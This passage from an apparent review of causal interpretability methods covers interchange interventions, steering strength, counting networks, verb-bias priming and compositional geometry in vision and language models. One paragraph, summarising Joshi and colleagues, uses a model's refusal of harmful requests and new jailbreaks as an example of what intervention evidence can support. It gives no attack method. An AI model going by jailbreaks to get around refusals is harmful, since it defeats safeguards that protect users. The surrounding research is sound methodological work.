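Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. This is partly right. The direction in the example does give a researcher control over the output, which is enough for someone who only wants control. But a claim about where the network keeps x is a claim about ordinary runs, and control alone doesn't establish that. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace swaps, and they look for the additional evidence that would make one trustworthy.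 Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, so the two sides probably don't disagree much.

### Explaining what a network will do next

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's result, because they count even a contrived mapping as a minimal kind of implementation. One could treat the proof as a recipe for building controls that change one variable without disturbing the others. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

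1. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does. They may also want to know how it will behave after further training, or on a task whose limits nobody has defined.
2. So a good explanation should help them predict behaviour they haven't observed.
3. An algorithm helps with this only if the network treats new inputs as instances of the same algorithm.
4. If a mapping has little to do with how the network itself works, there is little reason to expect this.
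5. So a claim that is meant to explain the network needs a more natural mapping, one that still works on new inputs.

The child who passes with faces but fails with arrows doesn't treat the new inputs this way. To do so, the child would have to take "up" and "down" as values of the inputs A3 and A4, so that the same state registers both matching faces and matching arrows.

The conclusion is weaker than the full standard because it requires the variable to work for new inputs, but not for values that no input would produce and a researcher must set by hand.

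### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Whether causal variables actually help with prediction is an empirical question. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied it mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They tried to predict whether the model's answer to a given question was correct, using five tasks:

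- identifying the person who receives an object in a short story
- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country that a city belongs to
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- pretending not to know the Harry Potter books when told to do so.

The researchers compared four methods. Confidence scores use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Correctness probing trains a linear classifier to distinguish hidden states that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. The other two methods start from a variable the researchers located with distributed alignment search. Value probing trains a classifier to recognize the variable's values, and an unclear value counts as a sign of error.

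The fourth method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable still has its expected causal effect. In the story task, the variable records whether the recipient was named first or second. Huang and colleagues copy its value from the run on a new question into runs on questions the model answered correctly. If the model answered the new question with the second name, each of those runs should now produce the second name in its own story. The more reliably this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.

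Huang and colleagues fitted all the methods on ordinary questions and then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as using a different currency sign. They scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table covers seven of the ten changes. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe uses the last token of the question.

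| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Stories: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exams: misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
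| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84 percent better than that of earlier methods. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but the probe's score fell far more when the currency sign changed. Many features predicted correctness on ordinary questions. Few still did on changed questions, and most of those had causal effects on the answer. Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation.

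The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. The high-level model for that task describes only how the language model selects an option, not how it handles algebra or law. With the changed currency sign, the score also fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when Huang and colleagues compared the model's first output tokens instead of checking for "yes" or "no".

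For stories and prices, the proposed algorithm already gives the right answer, so this method isn't needed to check the model's. The results are more useful as a test of the variables, and they show that even a variable with a nearly perfect match can be a poor guide to new inputs. Variables with higher interchange scores usually predicted correctness better, but once scores approached 100 percent, further increases didn't improve prediction. Some features in early layers had high interchange scores but still predicted correctness poorly on changed questions, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

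These experiments support the prediction argument but leave two gaps. Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings, so they didn't test whether natural mappings predict better than contrived ones. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names is closer to that comparison. The changes also mostly affected the setting of a question rather than the variable's possible values, so the results provide little evidence about whether a feature would work at a value nobody had used to find it.

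### Which claims an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence allows. They sort claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

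- If activity in a layer predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. They can't say that the layer represents or computes it.
- If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions. They can't say that they have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
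- If they know which change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak, they can say so about that run. To extend the claim to other prompts, they need a model of the underlying structure.

On this view, an interchange score is evidence about average effects on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues also stress that several hypotheses may fit all the available evidence equally well. For instance, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't tell which one a feature tracks until they find cases where only one changes.

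In the abstract of its ICML 2026 version, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls for robustness to changes in the data and "compositionality of interventions". These requirements resemble the range and combination conditions but are broader, since changes in the data include new settings as well as new values.

### Does systematicity rule out contrived mappings?

In principle, testing more values and combinations can't rule out contrived mappings. Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers every input and every joint swap of several variables. It shows that some contrived mapping passes all these tests, as long as each value can arise from some input. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a mapping for values that no input can produce.

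In practice, researchers can make such mappings much harder to find by fixing the mapping before running the tests. A mapping that only stores answers for the localization data has none for later cases. This is probably why the mapping for the random Pythia network failed on new names.

But a flexible mapping can also learn a rule. In the same-or-different experiment, the mappings for random networks scored more than 80 percent on unseen objects, so they must have learned something about sameness that the networks had not. The same could happen with addition. Suppose a mapping reads x and y from the network's activity, replaces x with 8, adds the numbers itself, and sets the activity so that the network outputs the sum. It would work for untested values and pairs in any network that can output the sums, so the mapping would be systematic whether or not the network was.

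The range and combination conditions are therefore informative only when the mapping is too simple to do the task by itself. A straight-line encoding is a good choice where it works, because once researchers have fitted its starting point and step to the numbers 1 to 5, they have nothing left to adjust when they test it on 8. Fitting the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights is still a useful check.

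These checks would not expose the dormant pathway in the adding network, because the mapping there was simple and linear and worked for all numbers. Researchers also have to check that the parts of the feature that change the output are the same parts that carry x in ordinary runs.

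## Setting a variable to values outside the tested range

In 1998, the psychologist Gary Marcus described a simple task on which neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. A network learns to copy binary numbers from input to output, but trains only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. People who see such examples usually copy odd numbers correctly. Standard feedforward networks usually don't, as *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) recounts.

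These networks fail on odd numbers because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The last digit of every training input is 0, so the weights leading from it never change, and the network learns to output 0 in the last place. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes the same problem geometrically. With five binary digits, the even numbers from 0 to 30 lie in a four-dimensional subspace, and the odd numbers are displaced from it at right angles, so the training data doesn't show how the output should change in that direction.

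Marcus concluded that networks without variables cannot truly learn rules like "copy whatever is there", but later work showed that some networks can. One model in *Extrapolation in NLP* slides the same small set of weights across every position, so what it learns from the first four digits also applies to the fifth. Another turns the digits into a single number and fits a straight line, which works for numbers of any size. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) found that a learner can partly extend an identity rule to new symbols if it represents symbols as distributed patterns, but not if it has a separate unit for each symbol.

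These answers depend on an architecture or encoding that suits the task, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee success. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them from −20 to 20. Errors grew steeply on both sides of the training range. Lake and Baroni's network, which could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, may have had a similar problem.

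Researchers who fit a direction to hidden states can make the same mistake as Marcus's network, because a rule that fits the localization data may be wrong everywhere else. The range condition tests for this by setting the variable to values outside that data, often ones the model was trained on.

### Number variables in counting networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for a number variable in networks whose training data contained no numbers. Each network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and then a trigger token. It must then output as many response tokens as there were object tokens and stop. One version of the task has three kinds of object token, and another uses the same token for objects and responses.

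They compared three algorithms that would solve the task:

- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each object and falls with each response. The algorithm stops when the count reaches 0. A second variable, the phase, records whether the trigger has appeared.
- Up-Up keeps one count of objects and another of responses, and stops when they are equal.
- The third algorithm keeps no running count. At every step it looks back at all the tokens, scores each object as 1 and each response as −1, and adds up the scores.

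Most of the experiments used distributed alignment search. A trial counted as correct only if, after the swap, the network produced the right number of responses and then stopped. The table shows accuracy for two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which read one token at a time and carry a single hidden state forward.

| Network and task | Up-Down: count | Up-Up: object count | Up-Up: response count |
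|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, three kinds of object | 95% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, three kinds of object | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, same token for objects and responses | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM, same token for objects and responses | 96% | 86% | 80% |

With three kinds of object, both types of network clearly match Up-Down best. The count is spread over many neurons. In one small LSTM, two neurons closely tracked the count, but copying both gave the predicted behaviour only 40 percent of the time.

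The GRUs that used the same token throughout matched neither algorithm. The researchers then allowed any invertible linear mapping instead of only rotations, so the subspaces for different variables no longer had to be perpendicular. The score for the Up-Down count rose to 99 percent, and the scores for the two Up-Up counts rose to 97 and 98 percent. The Up-Down count is the object count minus the response count, so a linear mapping can compute it from the two Up-Up counts. A high score under this looser mapping shows that researchers can control the count, but it doesn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses.

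Transformers solved the task differently from the recurrent networks. Replacing a two-layer transformer's latest hidden state with one from another run had no effect on its behavior in about 96 percent of trials. A search for a running count reached only 11 to 13 percent, while a search for each token's score reached 80 percent or more. In a simplified one-layer transformer, adding or subtracting one token's contribution moved the stopping point as predicted every time. So only the recurrent networks seem to have a running count that researchers could set.

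The recurrent networks' count was graded. Copying it worked less well when the numbers were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. One likely cause is that the networks had more practice with small numbers, since a network that counts to 15 also passes through 3. The data used to find the count also included more small numbers. If the count gets less exact as it rises, a test beyond 20 should probably show growing errors rather than a sudden breakdown.

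These experiments don't include such a test. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the networks' training, and the recurrent networks still scored above 99 percent over all 20 quantities. But any network that counts to 10 passes through 4, so leaving out trials with four objects doesn't keep the count of 4 out of training. The copied values also came from real runs with at most 20 objects. In one LSTM, the count moved along a line in roughly equal steps, so researchers could test the range condition there. They could fit the step size on counts up to 10, set the count to 15 by taking five more steps, and check whether the network gives 15 responses.

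### A graded variable in language

Setting a variable by rule, instead of copying it, is what Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, do with verb bias. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and each verb favours one form to some degree. The researchers measured a model's bias for each of 22 verbs as a number between 0 and 1:

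bias = p("to" form) / [p("to" form) + p(other form)]

People and language models also tend to repeat a sentence form they have just encountered, which psychologists call priming. Zhou and colleagues extracted 2,200 steering vectors from the older open model Llama-2-13B as it processed series of sentences with the same verb and form. Adding one of these vectors to the hidden state for a new sentence primed the model in the expected direction from layer 15 onward.

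To edit the bias in a vector, they first reduced the vectors to the 50 directions in which they vary most. They then fitted a regression with weights β that predicts the bias from a vector's position z in this smaller space. To reach a chosen value, they moved z the shortest distance that changes the prediction by the right amount:

Δz = β · (target − current prediction) / ‖β‖²

Without any editing, vectors from verbs that favour the "to" form pushed the model further towards that form. Replacing each bias b with 1 − b reversed the relationship. Setting every verb's bias to 1, or every verb's to 0, almost eliminated the differences between verbs.

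No real verb has a bias of exactly 0 or 1, so the last two settings lie outside the values used to fit the direction. The result is encouraging, but the researchers predicted only that the verbs would become alike, not how strongly each vector would then affect the model. The verbs would also look alike if the direction stopped having any further effect past a certain point. For a stricter test, they could fit the direction on verbs with moderate biases and predict the size of the effect for strongly biased ones. They did leave out one verb at a time when testing probes, and from about layer 10 the predicted and actual biases of the omitted verbs correlated at around 0.8. That supports the reading of the variable but doesn't test the edits.

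Zhou and colleagues also tried to edit an error signal. In people, and in language models that read the priming sentences in the ordinary way, an unexpected form primes more strongly than an expected one. This suggests that priming depends on the difference between the verb's bias and the form that actually appeared:

error = b − s

where s is 1 for the "to" form and 0 for the other. A probe could recover this quantity from the steering vectors, with a correlation of up to 0.91 for omitted verbs. Editing it also changed the model's preferences in the predicted pattern from layer 15 onward. Yet the unedited vectors didn't produce stronger priming for unexpected forms. They did the opposite.

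So the researchers could read and set a quantity in the vectors, but adding the vectors unedited did not have the effect expected from that quantity. Passing the range condition wouldn't have revealed this. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the error signal overlaps heavily with information about which form appeared. Some of the effect of editing the signal may come from changing that information instead.

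### Number directions in language models

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) studied sums of numbers with two to ten digits in three open models. Linear probes predicted the numbers well on average, but came within 1 percent of the exact value less than half the time. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number, so equal steps along a probe's direction multiply the number by the same factor.

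Zhu and colleagues then added the direction for the answer to the hidden states of Mistral-7B. They counted any increase in the answer as a success, and in the best case, with the change applied to six layers, they succeeded 73 percent of the time. The probe can be used to make a more precise prediction. If W is its list of weights, adding a step of length a along W in one layer raises the predicted base-2 logarithm by a‖W‖, so the answer should grow by a factor of 2 to the power a‖W‖. A direction that only made the model favour larger numbers would pass their test without matching this prediction.

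Another of their experiments suggests that the model doesn't use each input number as a single quantity. While the model computed 5678 + 1234, the researchers copied in activity from a run in which the first number was 9999. Copying it at the first digit gave 10912, the answer to 9678 + 1234, and copying it at the second digit gave 7212, the answer to 5978 + 1234. Each digit contributed separately, although a probe at a later digit could read the value of all the digits so far. A high-level model with a variable for each digit therefore fits better than one with a single variable for the whole number.

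The later evidence that language models place numbers on a helix is another reason for caution, because a straight line soon leaves the curve.

### How far can researchers push a direction?

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied how a model's behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. They analysed a simplified model mathematically and checked the predictions on eleven language models. As the strength increases, most individual words related to the target concept become more likely and then less likely, while a few words come to dominate. The chance that the concept appears in the text mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The model gets worse at predicting ordinary text when steered in either direction, and the decline is at first proportional to the square of the strength.

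At extreme strengths, the prompt stops mattering. Transformers rescale their hidden states to a standard size, so for a hidden state h, steering direction v and strength a, the result is roughly

(h + a·v) / ‖h + a·v‖ → v / ‖v‖ as a grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if researchers push the original state h far enough along a variable's direction, the output depends only on the direction, not on h. Every claim about a variable will therefore fail at that distance, whether or not it is true in the range that matters.

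Many researchers choose a steering strength by looking for where the benefits stop. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tried strengths from −2 to 2 and chose the largest one at which the effect was still rising. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), accuracy on two reasoning tests improved with moderate steering and began to fall at the highest strength. Choosing a strength this way is sensible for controlling a model, but it would be circular as a test of a variable, because it removes the settings at which the claim fails.

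How strongly a feature is activated is also different from which value the variable takes. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, changed features such as "plural" to alter translations, sometimes setting them far above or below any level that occurs naturally. A noun is either singular or plural, so the high-level model has no value for "ten times as plural". Such a setting may be useful for forcing the plural, but it doesn't test the range condition.

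Even at moderate strengths, steering can work on average but fail on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours and found that steering worked more reliably when the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. Braun suspects that behaviours that can't be steered reliably don't have a linear representation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites research reporting that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that adding their vector has the opposite effect.

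### When the intervention causes the failure

The main objection to the range condition is that setting a variable to an extreme value may create activity the model never normally produces. If the model then fails, the cause may be the intervention rather than a false claim about the variable. Success is also open to doubt, because the activity may produce the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

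Ordinary swaps can also produce states outside a model's natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a state r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent further out than any natural state. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the swapped coordinates avoid this problem. Three common methods, including distributed alignment search, also produced unnatural states in real language models.

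An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer ignores a direction, movement along it changes nothing. If the network responds only to whether a quantity is positive or negative, its exact size doesn't matter. But a shift can also switch on parts of the network that are normally silent, like the dormant pathway in the adding network. Grant, Han and colleagues built a circuit that classifies an input as A if three units have a positive total, and as B otherwise. They then shifted B's activity by the average difference between A and B:

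| Activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind of input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind of input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind of input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift turns B into A both times. In the first case, though, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

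Such a shift can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the same shift gives A in most contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, C, which those contexts would not produce naturally. Repeating an intervention in many different prompts makes these effects easier to catch, though nobody can test every context.

### Controls for unnatural activity

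One control is to make an equally large change in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a direction in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, that switches its output from English to Chinese. Steering along it at one layer made 99.4 percent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random changes of the same size. The switch therefore didn't come from disturbing the model in general. The control gave a less clear result in a small Llama model, where random changes to the late layers also caused some drift between languages.

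However, random directions are a fairly easy comparison. Srivastav chose the language direction from those along which the model's activity naturally varies most, while the model may barely respond to most random directions. A harder control would use another direction with as much natural variation, such as one that separates formal from informal text.

Researchers can also measure how realistic the altered state is. Grant, Han and colleagues compare the distance between altered and natural states with the distance between two sets of natural states. They also suggest recording which units become active, a check that would reveal unit 3 in their circuit.

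Another option is to move the altered state back to the nearest natural-looking one before the run continues. In the circuit, Grant, Han and colleagues treat any mixture of the two real A patterns as natural. After this correction, the circuit no longer classifies the shifted state as A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect was unnatural. But the corrected state is the midpoint between the two A patterns, which no input produces, and the circuit gives it a total of 0 even though it classifies both patterns as A. The correction depends on how well the researchers have described natural activity, and a poor description can make a successful intervention fail.

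A more promising approach is to favor realistic states when fitting the mapping. For each swap, Grant, Han and colleagues average the natural states that have the intended combination of values, and train the mapping to produce states close to that average. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this made the altered states more natural without reducing accuracy. They also fitted mappings on some classes of an artificial ten-class dataset and tested them on others. Mappings that had produced less natural states during fitting did worse on the new classes, and how natural those states were accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. The data were simple, but the result suggests that researchers can predict which mappings will fail on new values by checking how natural their states are on familiar ones.

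This method needs natural examples of the intended value, so it can't be used for a value that no input produces. Many tests of the range condition use values that inputs can produce. For example, researchers who located a feature using the numbers 1 to 5 can give the model an 8 and record its activity. As long as they don't use that recording to fit the encoding, they can compare it with the state they construct for 8.

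### Passing, failing and undecidable tests

Suppose researchers have fitted a straight-line encoding to the numbers 1 to 5, and the model answers correctly when a user types 8. They then set the feature to 8 in runs on smaller numbers. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| Result | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model gives the exact answers predicted for 8 in varied prompts. The constructed state is close to natural states for 8, and equally large changes in other directions don't give these answers. | The feature and the encoding work at 8. |
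| Encoding fails | The constructed pattern gives wrong answers, but copying the feature from a real run on 8 gives the right ones. | The feature can hold 8, but the straight line doesn't lead to the right pattern. |
| Feature fails | Copying the feature from a real run on 8 also gives wrong answers, although copying works for 1 to 5. | The claim holds only for the smaller numbers. The model probably handles 8 in some other way. |
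| Undecidable | The constructed state is far from any natural one, the output breaks down, and researchers have no real run on the value to copy from. | The test provides no evidence either way about the variable at that value. |

Copying the value from a real run is the most useful step after a failure, because researchers then don't have to guess how the model encodes the number. The copied value can still conflict with traces of the old number elsewhere in the hidden state. But swaps among the numbers 1 to 5 create the same kind of conflict, so if those swaps work and the swap to 8 doesn't, the conflict alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

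For larger numbers, researchers should report the first value at which the predictions go wrong and how quickly the errors grow. Gradually increasing errors, like those in the counting networks, suggest that the variable becomes less precise. If the answers stay correct up to 5 and then stop changing, the model may be using a capped quantity, as network Q does. If the model starts repeating itself or its answers no longer depend on the prompt, the value is probably too large for the output to be evidence about the variable.

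## Setting two variables at once

A claim about a variable can hold for every value researchers have tested and still fail for a new pair of values. This happens with network R, which adds an extra 3 when both of its numbers exceed 3. The combination condition is meant to catch such failures.

### Order and interference

Interventions that set x and y to chosen values are independent if their order makes no difference, as Geiger and colleagues require, and if changing x does not change the reading for y.

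Overlapping directions, like the earlier pair with a dot product of 0.6, violate both requirements. In two dimensions, such a pair could be w_X = (1, 0) and w_Y = (0.6, 0.8). If w_Y were (0, 1) instead, raising x wouldn't change y, and setting the two variables in either order would give the same result.

Two fixed steering vectors can pass the order test and still interfere badly with each other. Adding 5w_X and then 2w_Y gives the same hidden state as adding 2w_Y first, because vector addition doesn't depend on order, but each addition still moves both readings.

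Researchers can sometimes get around an overlap by writing along different directions from the ones they read. In the example, adding (1, −0.75) raises x by 1 and leaves y unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Adding (0, 1.25) raises y by 1 and leaves x unchanged. But this works only if the later layers read the variables along w_X and w_Y, and a successful probe doesn't establish that.

When x and y are stored along orthogonal directions in the hidden state, setting one doesn't change the stored value of the other, but this doesn't determine how later layers use the two values. R could store x and y this way and still add its extra 3.

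The joint effect of two interventions also doesn't have to equal the sum of their separate effects. If the high-level causal model multiplies x and y, and they start at 2 and 4, then raising x to 3 adds 4 to the product and raising y to 5 adds 2, but doing both adds 7. A network whose output rose by only 6 under both interventions would fail the combination condition for multiplication.

### The geometry that new combinations require

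We can find out whether orthogonality matters by working out what hidden states must look like in a network that handles new combinations perfectly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) does this for models that turn an image into a single vector, called an embedding. Training images often show a cat on a person and hardly ever a person on a cat, but the same classifier for "person" should work on both.

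They describe each image by k concepts, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, which makes n^k combinations. The image model stays fixed. For each concept, someone trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of some combinations and then tests it on all of them. Uselis and colleagues ask for three properties:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the embedding space gets exactly those labels from the classifiers.
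- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label every combination correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

Their theorem covers concepts with two values each, and classifiers trained by gradient descent with a standard loss. The permitted subsets are either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or all those made of one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three properties hold, the embedding z of every combination must be a sum with one vector per concept:

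z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

where c_i is the value of concept i. The step from one value of a concept to the other must also be orthogonal to the corresponding step for every other concept.

A small example shows why overlap causes trouble. With two concepts, the permitted subsets are any three of the four combinations. Both of these sets of embeddings are sums, but only one has orthogonal steps:

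| | Overlapping steps | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Suppose the colour classifier trains on every combination except the red square. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the colours, which in both columns is the vertical line at 0.5, halfway between the two circles. The orthogonal red square lies at 0 on the horizontal axis, so the classifier correctly labels it red. The overlapping one lies at 0.6, so the classifier mislabels it blue. If the overlap were below 0.5, the label would be right, but the boundary would still depend on which three combinations the classifier had seen, which violates stability.

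The general proof also relies on the widest gap. When a training set consists of one combination and its k neighbours, only one example has the changed value of a given concept, so that example must lie at the edge of the gap. Stability means that every such training set gives the same boundary, so every combination lies at an edge. All blue things therefore get the same colour score, whatever their shape. Uselis and colleagues use this to show that changing red to blue always moves the embedding by the same vector, at right angles to the boundary, which makes the embedding a sum. Changing the shape never alters the colour score, so the shape and colour steps are orthogonal. Conversely, in the same setting, sums with orthogonal steps guarantee transfer and stability.

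This result depends heavily on stability. Without it, Uselis and colleagues could construct embeddings on which linear classifiers label every combination perfectly, even though a sum of one vector per concept accounts for as little as 32 percent of the variation. The success of Redhardt and colleagues' linear probes is therefore compatible with both orthogonal sums and a much less orderly arrangement.

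The theory also limits how many concepts fit in one vector. An embedding of k concepts needs at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three two-valued concepts form eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. A stricter kind of classifier, which gives one fixed score for every match and another for every mismatch, needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, where n is the number of values per concept. For ten concepts with 100 values each, the minimum is 991 dimensions with the stricter classifier and 10 without it.

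### How closely vision models fit

Uselis and colleagues then measured real image models from three families. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The test images systematically varied four to seven concepts.

To find the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the embeddings of all the red images. They then calculated how much of the variation the sums of these vectors explained. The R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They had first rescaled the embeddings so that no single direction could dominate. Without rescaling, the R² can be misleadingly high. It is 0.991 in one of their artificial examples, even though the embedding contains nothing about the second concept.

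The steps for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average overlap of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. In an untrained model the average was 0.32, so training seems to separate the concepts. But small overlaps are common in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these embeddings, overlap by about 0.03 on average.

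Models with more additive embeddings also did better on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three main datasets, accuracy rose with R², and the untrained model had the lowest score on both measures. The pattern held across many training set sizes, although it flattened out where most models were close to perfect.

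This is reasonable support for the theory, but only a correlation across models. A model that is better at vision might have both tidier embeddings and more accurate classifiers without one causing the other. Nobody changed a model's geometry to see whether its accuracy would change. The experiments also tested only whether classifiers could read the concepts, not whether researchers could set them.

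The variety of combinations in training probably matters more than the amount of data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that models developed more additive structure when they saw more of the possible combinations, but that more data alone did not lead to success on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues similarly found that scale helped only if the training tasks covered enough of the space of possible tasks.

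### Separate parts can still combine badly

Many networks have to compute something from several parts, not just name each part as a classifier does. A network that represents the parts cleanly may still compute the wrong result for new pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer may be an example, since it identified new pairs of modules but couldn't use them. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) explains mathematically how such failures can arise.

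They study kernel models, which here means models that keep their hidden states fixed and train only a final linear layer. These are a simplified stand-in for neural networks, and describe some very wide networks accurately. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume what they consider the best case, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They prove that for inputs with two parts, the output has this form:

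familiar pair: f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)
new pair: f₁(x) + f₂(y)

The extra term f₁₂ lets the model fit any training data, including arbitrary exceptions. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the model can only add a number for x to a number for y.

A model that scores new pairs by adding a separate contribution from each item cannot do some tasks. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the model should give AC and DF high scores and AF and DC low ones. But the scores for AC and DF add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and those for AF and DC add up to the same total, so at least one answer must be wrong. The variables B1 and B2 in the same-or-different circuit are judgments of this kind, so a network that computes them for new pairs must do more than add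 separate contributions from the two objects.

Even addition can go wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one failure a memorization leak. Training spreads the credit for each answer over everything the hidden state encodes, so if the hidden state encodes particular pairs as well as single numbers, part of the credit goes to the pairs. That part is missing when a new pair comes along, and the answer shrinks by a constant factor:

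m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number, and p is how many numbers the model has seen paired with every other number. Suppose S is 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the pair. If the model has trained only on pairs that include 0, then p = 1 and m is two-thirds, so it answers 4.67 when asked for 4 + 3. Adding all the pairs that include 1 or −1 to the training data raises the answer to 6.

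Deep networks trained on images made the same kind of mistake. They had to add the values assigned to two pictures placed side by side, and their answers for new pairs increased linearly with the correct sums, but with too shallow a slope. When the pictures were closer together, one type of network encoded the pair more strongly and the slope was even shallower, as the theory predicts. Training on more varied pairs made the slope steeper.

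A joint intervention could easily miss an error like this. Setting two features to a new pair of numbers would move the output in the right direction, and larger numbers would move it further. Only a test that checks the output against an exact prediction would reveal that the answer is a third too small.

The other failure is relying on a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. When Lippl and Stachenfeld held out a large block of combinations, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Kernel models then got either every new combination right or every one wrong, depending on how their hidden states encoded the inputs. Deep networks did worse than chance on that version, though they beat chance when the researchers held out fewer combinations. Separate parts therefore don't guarantee correct answers on new combinations,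 even for some tasks that an additive model could in principle solve.

### Does the theory apply to language models?

Uselis and colleagues' proof assumes fixed vectors and linear classifiers, and doesn't depend on images. A language model also uses a linear step to turn its last hidden state into a choice of the next token, so there is some reason to expect additive, nearly orthogonal structure in language models that handle new combinations well.

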